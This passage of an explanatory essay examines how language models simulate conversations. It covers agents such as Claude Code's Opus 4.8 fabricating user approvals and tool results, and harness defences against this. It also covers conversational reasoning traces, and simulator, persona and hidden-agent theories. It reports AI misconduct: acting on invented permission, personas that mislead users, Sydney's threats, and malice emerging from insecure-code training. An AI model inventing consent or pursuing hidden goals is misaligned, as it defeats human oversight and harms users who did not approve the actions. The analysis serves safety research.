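The problem continued after Opus 4.7. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent page, lists a bug report in which Opus 4.8 invented the output of its tools and even a user's instruction when part of a batch of simultaneous commands had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing. As in the other cases, something that would normally come next was missing.

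There is little evidence on whether the newest models still invent user messages. Anthropic's (2026) list of additions and changes to Claude Code between 30 October and 10 November doesn't mention the problem, although it covers the arrival of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The list includes more rules about whose answer counts. In some cloud sessions, for example, an automated script can no longer replace the user's answer to a question from Claude. These rules would be useful whether or not Fable 5.2 still invents user messages, so they don't show that the problem has gone.

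### Does the same sentence count for more under another name?

An invented message matters partly because models don't judge every sentence on its merits. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* with false claims, such as 5 × 16 = 96. They inserted a claim into a model's reasoning and kept only the problems on which the model failed to correct it. They then asked the model to check its reasoning and name any mistakes. In some versions, they also repeated the claim, byte for byte, as a user's message, a tool's result or an entry in the system's memory.

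The table shows how often a model explicitly rejected the claim:

| Model and task | Only in its own reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 93% |

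At least one change of role made a significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and the largest gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the model already caught most errors without help.

Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, so Chen and colleagues tried repeating it in the model's own reasoning. That raised Qwen's rate by only about 7 points. Putting the claim in tags with no role raised the rate by 23 points, and putting it in the system's memory raised it by 53.

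The effect on final answers was small. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim, so the label mainly changed whether they pointed out the error. Each combination had at most 30 problems, all chosen because the model had failed to correct itself at first.

The models were more critical of a claim when it came from someone else. In a separate test, Qwen adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time, but at most 3.3% of the time when the claim came from outside. These results may not carry over to invented users, because a model can check arithmetic but can't check whether Dwyer's typos were intentional, which only Dwyer knew. An approval such as "please deploy" isn't true or false, and its label determines whether the speaker had the right to give it.

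The resistance to outside claims was also easy to weaken. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen to treat its memory as true and not to verify it, its rate of adopting false claims from memory rose from 3.3% to 70%. Agents often receive instructions to trust their users.

### From an invented yes to a real action

An agent behaves well when it asks for permission before a risky step, but if an answer that nobody gave then appears in the transcript, the agent takes it as permission and goes ahead. Dwyer had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so nothing outside the model could stop it from following the invented instruction and publishing the article. He could republish the article in a minute, but a deleted database or a dismantled server might be much harder to restore.

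Long unattended runs increase the risk, because the agent has more chances to invent a message and nobody is there to object when it does. Suppose an agent checks on a training run every ten minutes and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing a message each time. Over a week it makes 1,008 checks, so the chance of at least one invented message is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁸, or about 64%.

People are also approving fewer commands themselves. This week in Claude's *Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default* (2026) reports that "auto mode" became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. Auto mode lets the agent work without asking about each command and flags only the dangerous ones.

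The most direct remedy is for the software to stop the output at a plain "Human:" at the start of a line, as well as at the special token, and then wait for a real person. It can also escape any tags in the model's output, which Cursor had failed to do. These measures work only against messages that the model writes, and only if the messages have a recognisable label. The instruction to deploy Dwyer's article, as he quotes it, had no such label.

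A stronger remedy is to record each message's sender outside the text, where the model can't change it, and have the harness check that record before treating a "yes" as permission. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an analysis of 58 releases from May to July, finds that Claude Code is moving in this direction. For example, one agent can pass work to another, but its message no longer counts as the user's approval. The July notice that no human input has occurred is a weaker protection, because it is still text that the model has to interpret correctly.

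Such a record is only as reliable as the code that writes it. Until a fix in June 2026, Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if somebody had typed them, according to Anthropic's release notes. In auto mode, these messages could approve an action waiting for permission.

For steps that can't be undone, the harness can also require confirmation from outside the transcript, such as a button press. If Priya must press a button before her agent can buy three bus tickets, and the model invents a "yes, book them" from her, she will see the odd reply in the transcript but the agent won't have bought the tickets. However, an agent working overnight may stop at the first such step and wait until morning. A setting that Anthropic added in November 2026 avoids the wait by refusing any action that would need permission and letting the agent continue with the rest.

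## Why do simulated conversations appear in models' reasoning?

Before answering Priya's question about the last bus, a reasoning model might write, "18:40. Wait, that's the winter timetable. When does the summer one start?" In the hikers' log, Oleg gave the time and Dana complained about the timetable. Here the model makes both remarks within its own turn, in one block of text with no usernames.

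A reasoning model is an assistant trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and the text that led to correct answers becomes more probable.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that this training leads models to simulate a discussion among several points of view, and that the discussion is part of why they reason well. There is good evidence that reasoning models write in a more conversational way, and fairly good evidence that something about this style helps them. The evidence that a trace contains more than one speaker is much weaker.

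### How conversational is the reasoning?

Kim and colleagues collected traces for 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with post-trained relatives that had not had the reasoning training. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each trace. The table shows how much more often the reasoning model's traces contained each behaviour at least twice, in percentage points:

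| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Changing perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Setting perspectives in conflict | – | +29.3 |
| Reconciling them | +19.1 | +34.4 |

The table has a gap because Kim and colleagues don't list conflict among the significant differences for DeepSeek-R1, although conflict is the behaviour that most suggests a debate.

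Reasoning models write much longer traces, and a longer text has more room for questions and second thoughts. The figures therefore compare models on the same problem and adjust for word count. According to *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a LessWrong essay, the differences appear with or without that adjustment. The essay also estimates from a chart that problems whose traces had conversational features averaged about 3.6 on a seven-point difficulty scale, compared with 2.3 for the rest. This could mean that hard problems call for debate, or only that models make more false starts on them.

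In one task, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." It proposed a phrase, then objected that this "adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original." DeepSeek-V3 also made suggestions but rarely objected to them.

### Can a judge model count voices?

The judge's counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement on the four behaviours ranged from 0.63 for questions and answers to 0.86 for conflicts. Agreement with another model, GPT-5.2, was higher. But there was only one human rater, and Kim and colleagues computed at least some of their agreement figures on just 80 traces.

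Counting speakers is harder than counting questions. Kim and colleagues told the judge to count the perspectives in a trace, complete a ten-item personality questionnaire for each, describe its expertise, and assign every part of the text to one of them. The judge found five perspectives in a chemistry problem, including a disagreeable "critical verifier", and seven in the sentence about hatred. *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* estimates that the judge found an average of about 2.9 perspectives in the reasoning models' traces and 1.4 in the others.

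To check these counts, Kim and colleagues removed the speaker labels from 1,196 transcripts of human debates and ran the judge on them. The judge's counts correlated at 0.86 with the true number of speakers. It assigned 82% of tokens to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

Those debates all had at least two participants, so the test shows that the judge can find speakers who exist, but not how many it would report in the notes of one person thinking aloud. A better test would be to run the judge on a mathematician's rough working, which may be full of "no, wait" and still have a single author. The average of 1.4 shows that the judge doesn't always report many speakers, but those traces contain little self-correction, so they are a poor test of whether it mistakes self-correction for another speaker.

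The personality scores are weaker still, because the debates came with biographies but no personality tests to check the scores against. Kim and colleagues could check the judge's descriptions of expertise against the biographies, and found a correlation of 0.55 for how varied the speakers' expertise was.

### What happens when only the right answer earns a reward?

Kim and colleagues also watched the behaviours develop. They started with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, and trained it on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The reward for each attempt was

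R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

The accuracy score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format score was 1 if the working and the answer were in the required places, and there was no score for conversation.

Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions with answers appeared first, and then changes of perspective and conflicts increased together. After about step 160, changes of perspective became less common as the model began to reach answers with fewer of them. Reconciliation hardly increased, and the model usually dropped one approach for another without combining them.

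At step 40, the model worked mechanically through combinations of numbers. By step 120, it wrote remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". The judge attributed this text to two personas, a methodical problem-solver and a more adventurous one who worked by trial and error. Kim and colleagues interpret "we" as a sign that the two personas recognised themselves as a group.

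The word "we" in a model's reasoning is weak evidence that the model is simulating two people, since it would probably write "we" either way. Mathematicians use "we" in papers with one author, and a sample of single-voice reasoning from Kim and colleagues includes the words "we can express m and n as 8a and 8b".

The rise in questions and conflicts is more informative. Suppose that 10% of a model's traces contain self-questioning, and that 30% of these reach the right answer, compared with 20% of the others. If each round of training kept only the correct traces and taught the model to reproduce them, the odds of self-questioning would grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. Its share would be 14% after one round and 86% after ten. (Real training is more gradual, and the success rates would change along the way.)

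A base model continuing a forum thread writes Dana's complaint because similar logs contain similar complaints, and in pretraining it would score just as well for predicting a mistaken complaint. In Countdown, by contrast, reward makes a habit more common if it accompanies correct answers. Reward can only strengthen what the model already writes occasionally, so prediction still matters. The back-and-forth in the model's reasoning probably comes from forum and chat data, and reward then makes it far more frequent than prediction alone would.

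Some conversational phrases may become more common during training without helping the model reach the right answer. The reward depends on the final answer, but training adjusts the probability of the whole reasoning trace. "Again no luck" could spread merely because successful traces tend to contain several failed attempts.

### Is dialogue better training than monologue?

A more direct test is to teach a model one style before the reinforcement learning begins. Kim and colleagues had a larger Qwen model write 600 dialogues that solved Countdown problems, with two to four personas in each. It also wrote single-voice solutions to the same 600 problems. They fine-tuned one copy of the small base model on dialogues and another on monologues, then gave both the same reinforcement learning. They repeated this with Llama-3.2-3B:

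| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogue | Accuracy after monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

According to *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, Qwen with no fine-tuning was at about 6% at step 40. Fine-tuning on monologue added 22 points, and fine-tuning on dialogue added ten points more than that, so most of the early advantage came from having any worked examples.

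It is less clear whether dialogue also produces a better final model. Kim and colleagues write in their main text that the dialogue-trained models reached higher final accuracy, but they write in the caption for the learning curves that the two groups eventually converge. According to the LessWrong essay, the curves converge for Qwen but not for Llama. If so, dialogue helped Qwen learn faster but made little difference to its final accuracy.

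Kim and colleagues conclude that conversational structure drives the improvement, since both groups had the same problems and the same correct answers. But in the sample dialogue, one persona gets 20 and points out that they need 32, and the other starts recalculating, while the sample monologue goes straight to the solution and checks it. If these samples are typical, the dialogues also taught the model to notice a failed attempt and try again, which is useful whether the reasoning has one voice or several. A monologue with the same mistakes and corrections would be a fairer comparison.

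The dialogue-trained model also learned faster on an unrelated task, telling true political headlines from fabricated ones. This comparison was with a model that had no prior fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether dialogue helped more than monologue would have. In the abstract listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* claims faster improvement only over base models and leaves out the comparison with monologue, perhaps just to save space.

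### What happens when researchers turn up the surprise?

Kim and colleagues also changed a model's activations directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model derived from DeepSeek-R1. One of the autoencoder's 32,768 features responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and about 66% of the sampled passages that activated it were conversational. The researchers added or subtracted a multiple of this feature at every token the model wrote, much as in the experiments with the Assistant axis.

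On 1,024 Countdown problems, accuracy was 27.1% without steering, 54.8% at a steering strength of +10 and 23.8% at −10. Positive steering also increased all four conversational behaviours and made the model check its results and backtrack more often.

Steering one feature doubled a model's accuracy, but it could have done so by keeping the model working for longer. In a published example, the unsteered model wrote a single paragraph and gave a wrong equation containing numbers that weren't in the puzzle. The steered model repeatedly wrote "Wait", tried many combinations, and finally found that (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, three attempts would solve 27% of problems and eight would solve 57%. That increase is about the size of the gain, and it doesn't require a second speaker.

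Kim and colleagues found that steering with randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than steering with random non-conversational ones. This is evidence that conversation helps, but the difference is small next to the 28-point gain from the surprise feature. Most of that gain must depend on something more specific than being conversational.

Features can also have misleading labels. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. The surprise feature might respond to words like "Oh!" rather than to a change of speaker, though this study didn't test that.

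Kim and colleagues used a structural equation model, which divides an effect among possible paths, to estimate how much conversational behaviour contributes to the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. They attribute more than 20% of the advantage to it, either directly or through habits such as checking. But this method requires assuming the direction of causation. If persistence produced both the self-questioning and the correct answers, the calculation could still attribute part of the advantage to self-questioning. The LessWrong essay also points out that this analysis can't prove causation.

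Two of the researchers later co-wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which makes the stronger claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy advantage on hard problems. The experiments show that changing one feature, or the style of the training examples, can change accuracy. They don't show that conversation explains the whole advantage of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that neither experiment included.

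### Is "Wait, that's wrong" a second speaker?

The judge's instructions counted "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict of perspectives, a definition broad enough to treat one person correcting their own arithmetic as a conversation. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion, and they add that some theories of human thought make the distinction unclear. A third possibility, which the LessWrong essay includes among the explanations that fit the evidence, is that the model has learned that certain phrases are useful and simulates nobody.

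No independent team seems to have repeated the training or steering experiments yet, but other researchers have studied the same habits without describing them as conversation. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small reasoning models with similar ordinary ones, using 15,282 traces. Self-correction appeared in 21–55% of the reasoning models' traces and 3–15% of the ordinary models'. Expressions of doubt appeared in 25–85% and 4–28%, respectively. These differences support the finding that reasoning training changes how models write.

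Some of these habits were more useful than others. Nyandwi and colleagues had a reasoning model solve each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared its attempts at the same problem. Attempts with self-correction were right about 27 percentage points more often than those without it. The difference was 5 points for considering alternatives and less than 1 point for expressing doubt. These are still correlations, but they suggest that fixing mistakes improves a model's reasoning more than making it resemble a lively discussion does.

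d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, seem at first to contradict Kim and colleagues. In over a million traces, they found a change of strategy in only about 6%. Such changes didn't become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy. But their definition was stricter, since the model had to abandon one strategy for another, and they counted doubtful cases as no change. Their training also achieved less. One model's accuracy on mathematics rose only from 31% to 35%, so reward had less opportunity to spread a useful habit than in the Countdown experiment.

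The researchers then asked models to try again after adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." The researchers chose the word "we" themselves. When they did this for answers the model had been uncertain about, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 8.4 percentage points. A well-timed "wait" can therefore help, even if the ones that models write spontaneously often don't.

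A model can also write an objection that has no effect on its answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step of a trace affects the final answer by making small changes to the numbers in that step or in the steps before it. In one example, they put errors into the earlier working but left a correct self-check in place, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check. In another, the model used the check to reach the right answer. Even in Kimi-K2.6, one of the largest models they tested, over 30% of the steps on mathematics problems had almost no effect on the answer.

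The remark about the winter timetable may have corrected the time of Priya's bus, or the model might have given her the same time without it. We can't tell just by reading the trace. We would have to change the remark and see whether the answer changed.

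## Are the simulated speakers characters?

Every post in a forum thread has a name on it, but researchers still disagree about what those names refer to. In a reasoning trace, it is hard to tell even whether a "wait" belongs to a second speaker.

Suppose a base model gets only a thread title, "Should dogs be allowed in mountain huts?", and writes the thread. Ruth says no because she's allergic. Kofi replies that his dog is cleaner than most hikers and that the rules allow dogs anyway. Lena asks for a link, and Kofi calls her a pedant. By the ninth post, all three are arguing about Kofi's divorce, and a moderator called Sten then locks the thread.

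Ruth and Kofi exist only in the text, so it isn't obvious who wants or bluffs when we say, as seems natural, that Ruth wants dogs kept out and that Kofi is bluffing about the rules.

### The simulator and the simulated

The simulator view distinguishes the trained network from the people it writes. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) credits the idea to a 2022 essay by janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models. On this view, the network resembles the laws of physics, and Ruth and Kofi resemble two chess players. The laws govern every move both players make but have no preference about who wins.

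The thread is a good argument for separating the network from the characters it writes. The same network writes both Ruth, who wants dogs kept out, and Kofi, who wants to bring his dog in. It would write the quarrel just as readily with their sides swapped, so neither wish can be the network's own.

Pretraining doesn't reward a network for making text easier to predict. It scores the network on text that people have already written, so the network's predictions can't change which tokens it has to predict next. The network could still have a single wish behind all the others, to predict text well, and that would give it a reason to make text easier to predict, for example by having Ruth post "no dogs" forever. Base models do sometimes get stuck in loops, but a tendency to copy from the context explains that without any wish.

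Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, not even simulated ones. They also reject the idea that a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has uncovered its real personality, because the user has brought out one more character and the base model has no authentic voice of its own.

### Can Kofi lie if the model can't?

In the role-play view, words such as "believes" and "lies" still apply, but to the role the model plays. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because its character isn't fully determined in advance.

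Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't choose one; it just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, regenerating the reply can produce a different object that fits just as well. Likewise, if Lena asks what Kofi's dog is called, the answer may be Biscuit in one run and Moss in the next. Shanahan and colleagues call the distribution over characters that still fit the text a "superposition". They add that a model could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes, and a reasoning model could do the same for the dog's name.

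The role-play view also suggests a way to test Kofi's claim about the rules. If we regenerate his post many times and the rules differ each time, the model is making them up. If they are always the same but wrong, the model may have learned a false fact, and Kofi is repeating it in good faith.

A deliberate liar might also be consistent, but his story should depend on what his listener knows. In an example from Shanahan and colleagues, a dishonest car dealer should lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. To test Kofi, we could have Lena mention that she has the rulebook open. If he suddenly becomes vague, he was probably bluffing, though an honest person might waver too.

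Role-play can still cause harm. Shanahan and colleagues point out that someone tricked into sending money to a real bank account won't care that the model was only playing a swindler. They limit their argument to base models and say that further training may start to break down the distinction between simulator and character.

### One character from the cast

According to the persona selection model, a theory described by Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives a model many personas, and further training (post-training) selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If developers rewarded a model for making Kofi's claim about the rules, the theory predicts that the Assistant would become more like Kofi in general, and perhaps ruder to people who ask for links.

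In experiments, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a desire to harm people, but this didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

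Critics object that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly would also have fit the theory. Defenders reply that the code only has to make malice more likely than it was before.

An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose the Assistant is initially malicious with probability 0.01, careless with probability 0.10 and competent with probability 0.89, and that these characters would write the insecure code with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02. By Bayes' rule, the code raises the probability of malice to 16% and of carelessness to 53%. Malice is then 16 times as likely as before, but carelessness is still the more likely explanation. The theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size, because nobody has measured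 the real probabilities. Publishing predictions before an experiment would be more convincing than explaining the results afterwards.

Some of the Assistant's odder behaviour looks borrowed from human characters. One Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

Other behaviour resembles no plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray someone with conflicting traits, who is knowledgeable but tends to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, and did it badly. That may be right, but the theory is hard to refute because it can explain any inhuman behaviour as a bad portrayal of a character.

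### Who makes the quarrel worse?

Ruth wants a hut without dogs, Kofi wants to bring his, Lena wants a link, and Sten presumably wants a quiet evening. The thread gets steadily nastier until Sten locks it, although none of them wants that.

Marks and colleagues describe a range of positions on where the agency in a model's output comes from. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. They had assistants in mind, but the main positions can also be applied to the thread:

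| Position | Where the goals are | Why the quarrel gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agent | In the network itself | It serves an aim that none of the speakers has |
| Router | In the characters, and in a simple mechanism that chooses between them | The mechanism keeps choosing the speaker who will inflame it |
| Neutral engine | Only in the characters | Quarrels like this usually do |
| Author or narrative | In an implied writer or the direction of the story | It leads up to the ending |

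People often draw the hidden agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled alien wearing a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues compare it to an actor playing Hamlet who makes the character argue for higher actors' pay, though the alien's aims may be incomprehensible. If Ruth, Kofi and Sten all found reasons to recommend the same brand of dog food, we might suspect a hidden agent of this kind.

A router, which switches between characters, is much simpler. In an example from Marks and colleagues, developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it. Or it could write as Alice most of the time but, when the Olympics come up, switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case neither character is lying, but the user is still misled. A model trained to keep people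 reading might likewise bring Kofi back whenever the thread went quiet, even though Kofi has no such goal.

Under the neutral-engine position, the network runs the characters without steering them towards goals of its own. Marks and colleagues compare the network in this view to an operating system. Post-training could still add something like a filter that removes swearing from everyone's posts, which would change what the characters say without giving the network a goal.

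A thread with several speakers matters most for the last position. In a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent Linda, David and, as Marks and colleagues note, the story's implicit author, because the irony comes from neither Linda nor David. An assistant could also be in a story in which it will become corrupt, like the hero of *Breaking Bad*, without planning to.

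The simulated thread has a coherent plot that none of its participants coordinates, but the plot alone is no evidence of an author. Real threads also get nastier until a moderator locks them, although nobody plans this. People answer the latest insult, others complain, and the moderator reads the complaints. A model that had learned only these habits would write threads that escalate and get locked in the same way.

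A base model writes one token at a time, but that doesn't rule out an author behind the simulated speakers. It writes novels the same way, and if novelists plant clues in the first chapter, a model that predicts novels well will plant them too.

Whether a base model writes as if there were an author should therefore depend on the kind of document it seems to be continuing. Suppose a thread with this title has a 5% chance of being a parody by a single writer. Then Kofi's dog eats the printed rules just before Sten arrives, a detail 20 times as likely in a parody as in a real thread. The odds of a parody rise from 1:19 to 20:19, or about 51%, and the rest of the thread should become more neatly plotted. The model infers the author from the text, much as it infers Ruth's temperament.

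A related proposal treats authors as more basic than characters. It holds that pretraining gives a network flexible circuits for simulating whoever wrote a text, and other circuits that set the author's traits. In a real thread the traits would change with each username, but in a parody of a thread a single author would write every user's posts. Post-training would fix the traits to those of a helpful assistant, and heavy reinforcement learning might later distort them until they no longer resembled those of anyone in the training data.

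The persona selection model can accommodate some of this. Marks and colleagues compare post-training to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different vertebrates. But they also point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human examples, so their goal-directed play can't have come from a persona. More reinforcement learning leaves more room for agency that doesn't come from a persona.

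### How much of a character is the Assistant?

Ruth is an invented person, but the model can base her on the many real people who have complained about dogs. Models had far less material for the first chatbot assistants. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that developers described the assistant in very little detail, leaving models to fill in the rest, partly from what people had written about AI. Anthropic concedes on its *assistant axis* page that even the people shaping the Assistant don't fully know who it is.

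In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist says that developers are always writing a character, whether or not they think of it that way, and should do it deliberately. On this view, they should also stop teaching the assistant to describe itself as a next-token predictor, because the network predicts the tokens and the assistant is a character it simulates.

Several readers thought the void was less unusual than it sounded. Richard Ngo replied to nostalgebraist that people also begin with vague identities, such as "I'm polite", and work out what those mean as they go along. In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) adds that one human body can express several characters, as when an actor improvises. But a person gets hungry, tired and lonely whichever character they adopt, and the assistant has no such needs to build a character around.

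Chris Leong objected that the void has been shrinking as developers specify their models' behaviour in more detail. This seems right, but a detailed specification doesn't guarantee a coherent character. Marks and colleagues say that, in their experience, personas did not become worse at predicting assistants' behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew a great deal that year. nostalgebraist, also going by impressions rather than measurements, may disagree. The *'AI mode collapse' directory* lists a 2026 post by nostalgebraist titled "LLM Assistant Personas Seem Increasingly Incoherent (Some Subjective Observations)".

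The readers also disagreed about how much the stories people tell about AI affect the assistant. Evan Hubinger argued that discussion of misbehaving AI might shift the odds between a good and a bad persona by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, and that post-training would easily overwhelm that shift. Vivek Hebbar doubted this comparison because training may be far from Bayesian.

janus worried about a subtler effect. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened users and declared its love for one. Suppose later models imitate Sydney, and developers penalise every mention of it. Those models might learn that all assistants are secretly like Sydney and have to hide it. janus would prefer to train them to acknowledge Sydney's influence and to see themselves as different. If this worry is justified, a story can shape how an assistant behaves even though no character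 in it planned the outcome.

David Krueger also raised the possibility that some personas might "take on a life of their own" and influence the others. That would make the simulator view less accurate over time, because a model in which one persona had gained influence over the rest would no longer be a neutral engine.

### Does anything need explaining except the text?

On a deflationary view, there are no characters. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) calls it a category error to think there is an entity on the other side of a chat. The essay describes language models as fundamentally good at reading, and gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient.

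Chatbot interfaces encourage people to mistake the network for the character it writes. Researchers at Rethink Priorities who are modeling consciousness in AI systems note that chatbots look like the apps people use to message their friends. But hardly anyone who read the thread about dogs would think the network was Ruth, since it also wrote Kofi's posts.

On the deflationary view, "Ruth is allergic" means only that, after Ruth's name, the model gives a high probability to text that an allergic person might write. This translation is accurate, but it still uses the idea of an allergic person to specify which text is likely. Describing Ruth's traits is also useful, because a reader who knows that she is allergic and short-tempered can predict her next post without doing any of the network's calculations. Forecasters likewise find it useful to talk about weather fronts, even though a front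 consists entirely of air and water.

A deflationist can accept all of this, because nobody thinks a weather front wants anything. Shanahan and colleagues agree that there is "no-one at home" in the model, and they disagree with the deflationist mostly about which vocabulary is more useful. The disagreement over hidden agents, by contrast, is about what models will do.

### What would tell the views apart?

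One test is to change Kofi without changing anyone else. Researchers could alter the network's activations on Kofi's posts to make him more conciliatory. Ruth would probably soften too, but perhaps only because she was answering a nicer Kofi. To rule this out, they could keep the wording of the existing posts fixed and compare only the probabilities for the next one. If Kofi's next post became milder while Ruth's stayed as sharp as before, the model would have a representation of Kofi that it could use separately. If everyone's next post became milder, the researchers would have changed the mood of the thread, which would better fit the view that the model simulates an author or narrative. Experiments on base models have already moved single facts from one person to another in this way, but a temperament is much harder to isolate.

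Another test looks for goals that persist across speakers. The closest result so far is the human's biased coin. Marks and colleagues consider three explanations for it: leaked traits, a tendency to predict stories that turn out as the assistant wants, and the possibility that the network itself has the assistant's preferences.

A single coin can't distinguish these explanations, but a simulated quarrel might. If a post-trained model continued the thread and its traits had leaked into the characters, Kofi himself should become more polite. If the model favoured certain stories, Kofi could stay rude while Sten arrived sooner. If the network had its own goal, the quarrel should still end some other way when the first is blocked. Suppose a base model and a post-trained model both end the quarrel peacefully in 80% of runs, and removing the moderator lowers the base model's rate to 50%. If the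 post-trained model's rate fell only to 78%, because Lena made peace or Kofi's battery died instead, that would suggest a goal that belongs to none of the speakers. The comparison with the base model is essential because real quarrels can also end in several ways.

The remaining test is how a post-trained model behaves outside the chat format. It usually continues a document much as a base model would, as with Claude's notebook file, and Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against a strong hidden agent. The exceptions, such as the coin and the refusal to continue instructions for making anthrax, suggest that the model is no longer purely a predictor. So do internal features that appear only after post-training, though these made up less than 1% of the features in one study Marks and colleagues cite. Many of these features relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions,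 and researchers can't yet tell whether they extend the Assistant or belong to something else.

Ordinary behaviour outside chat is only modest evidence against a hidden agent, because such an agent might reveal itself only in rare circumstances. Suppose we give it a 20% chance of existing, and give a set of tests a 30% chance of exposing it if it does. If the tests find nothing, the probability that it exists falls to 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%. To lower it much further, researchers would need tests that a hidden agent would be unlikely to pass.
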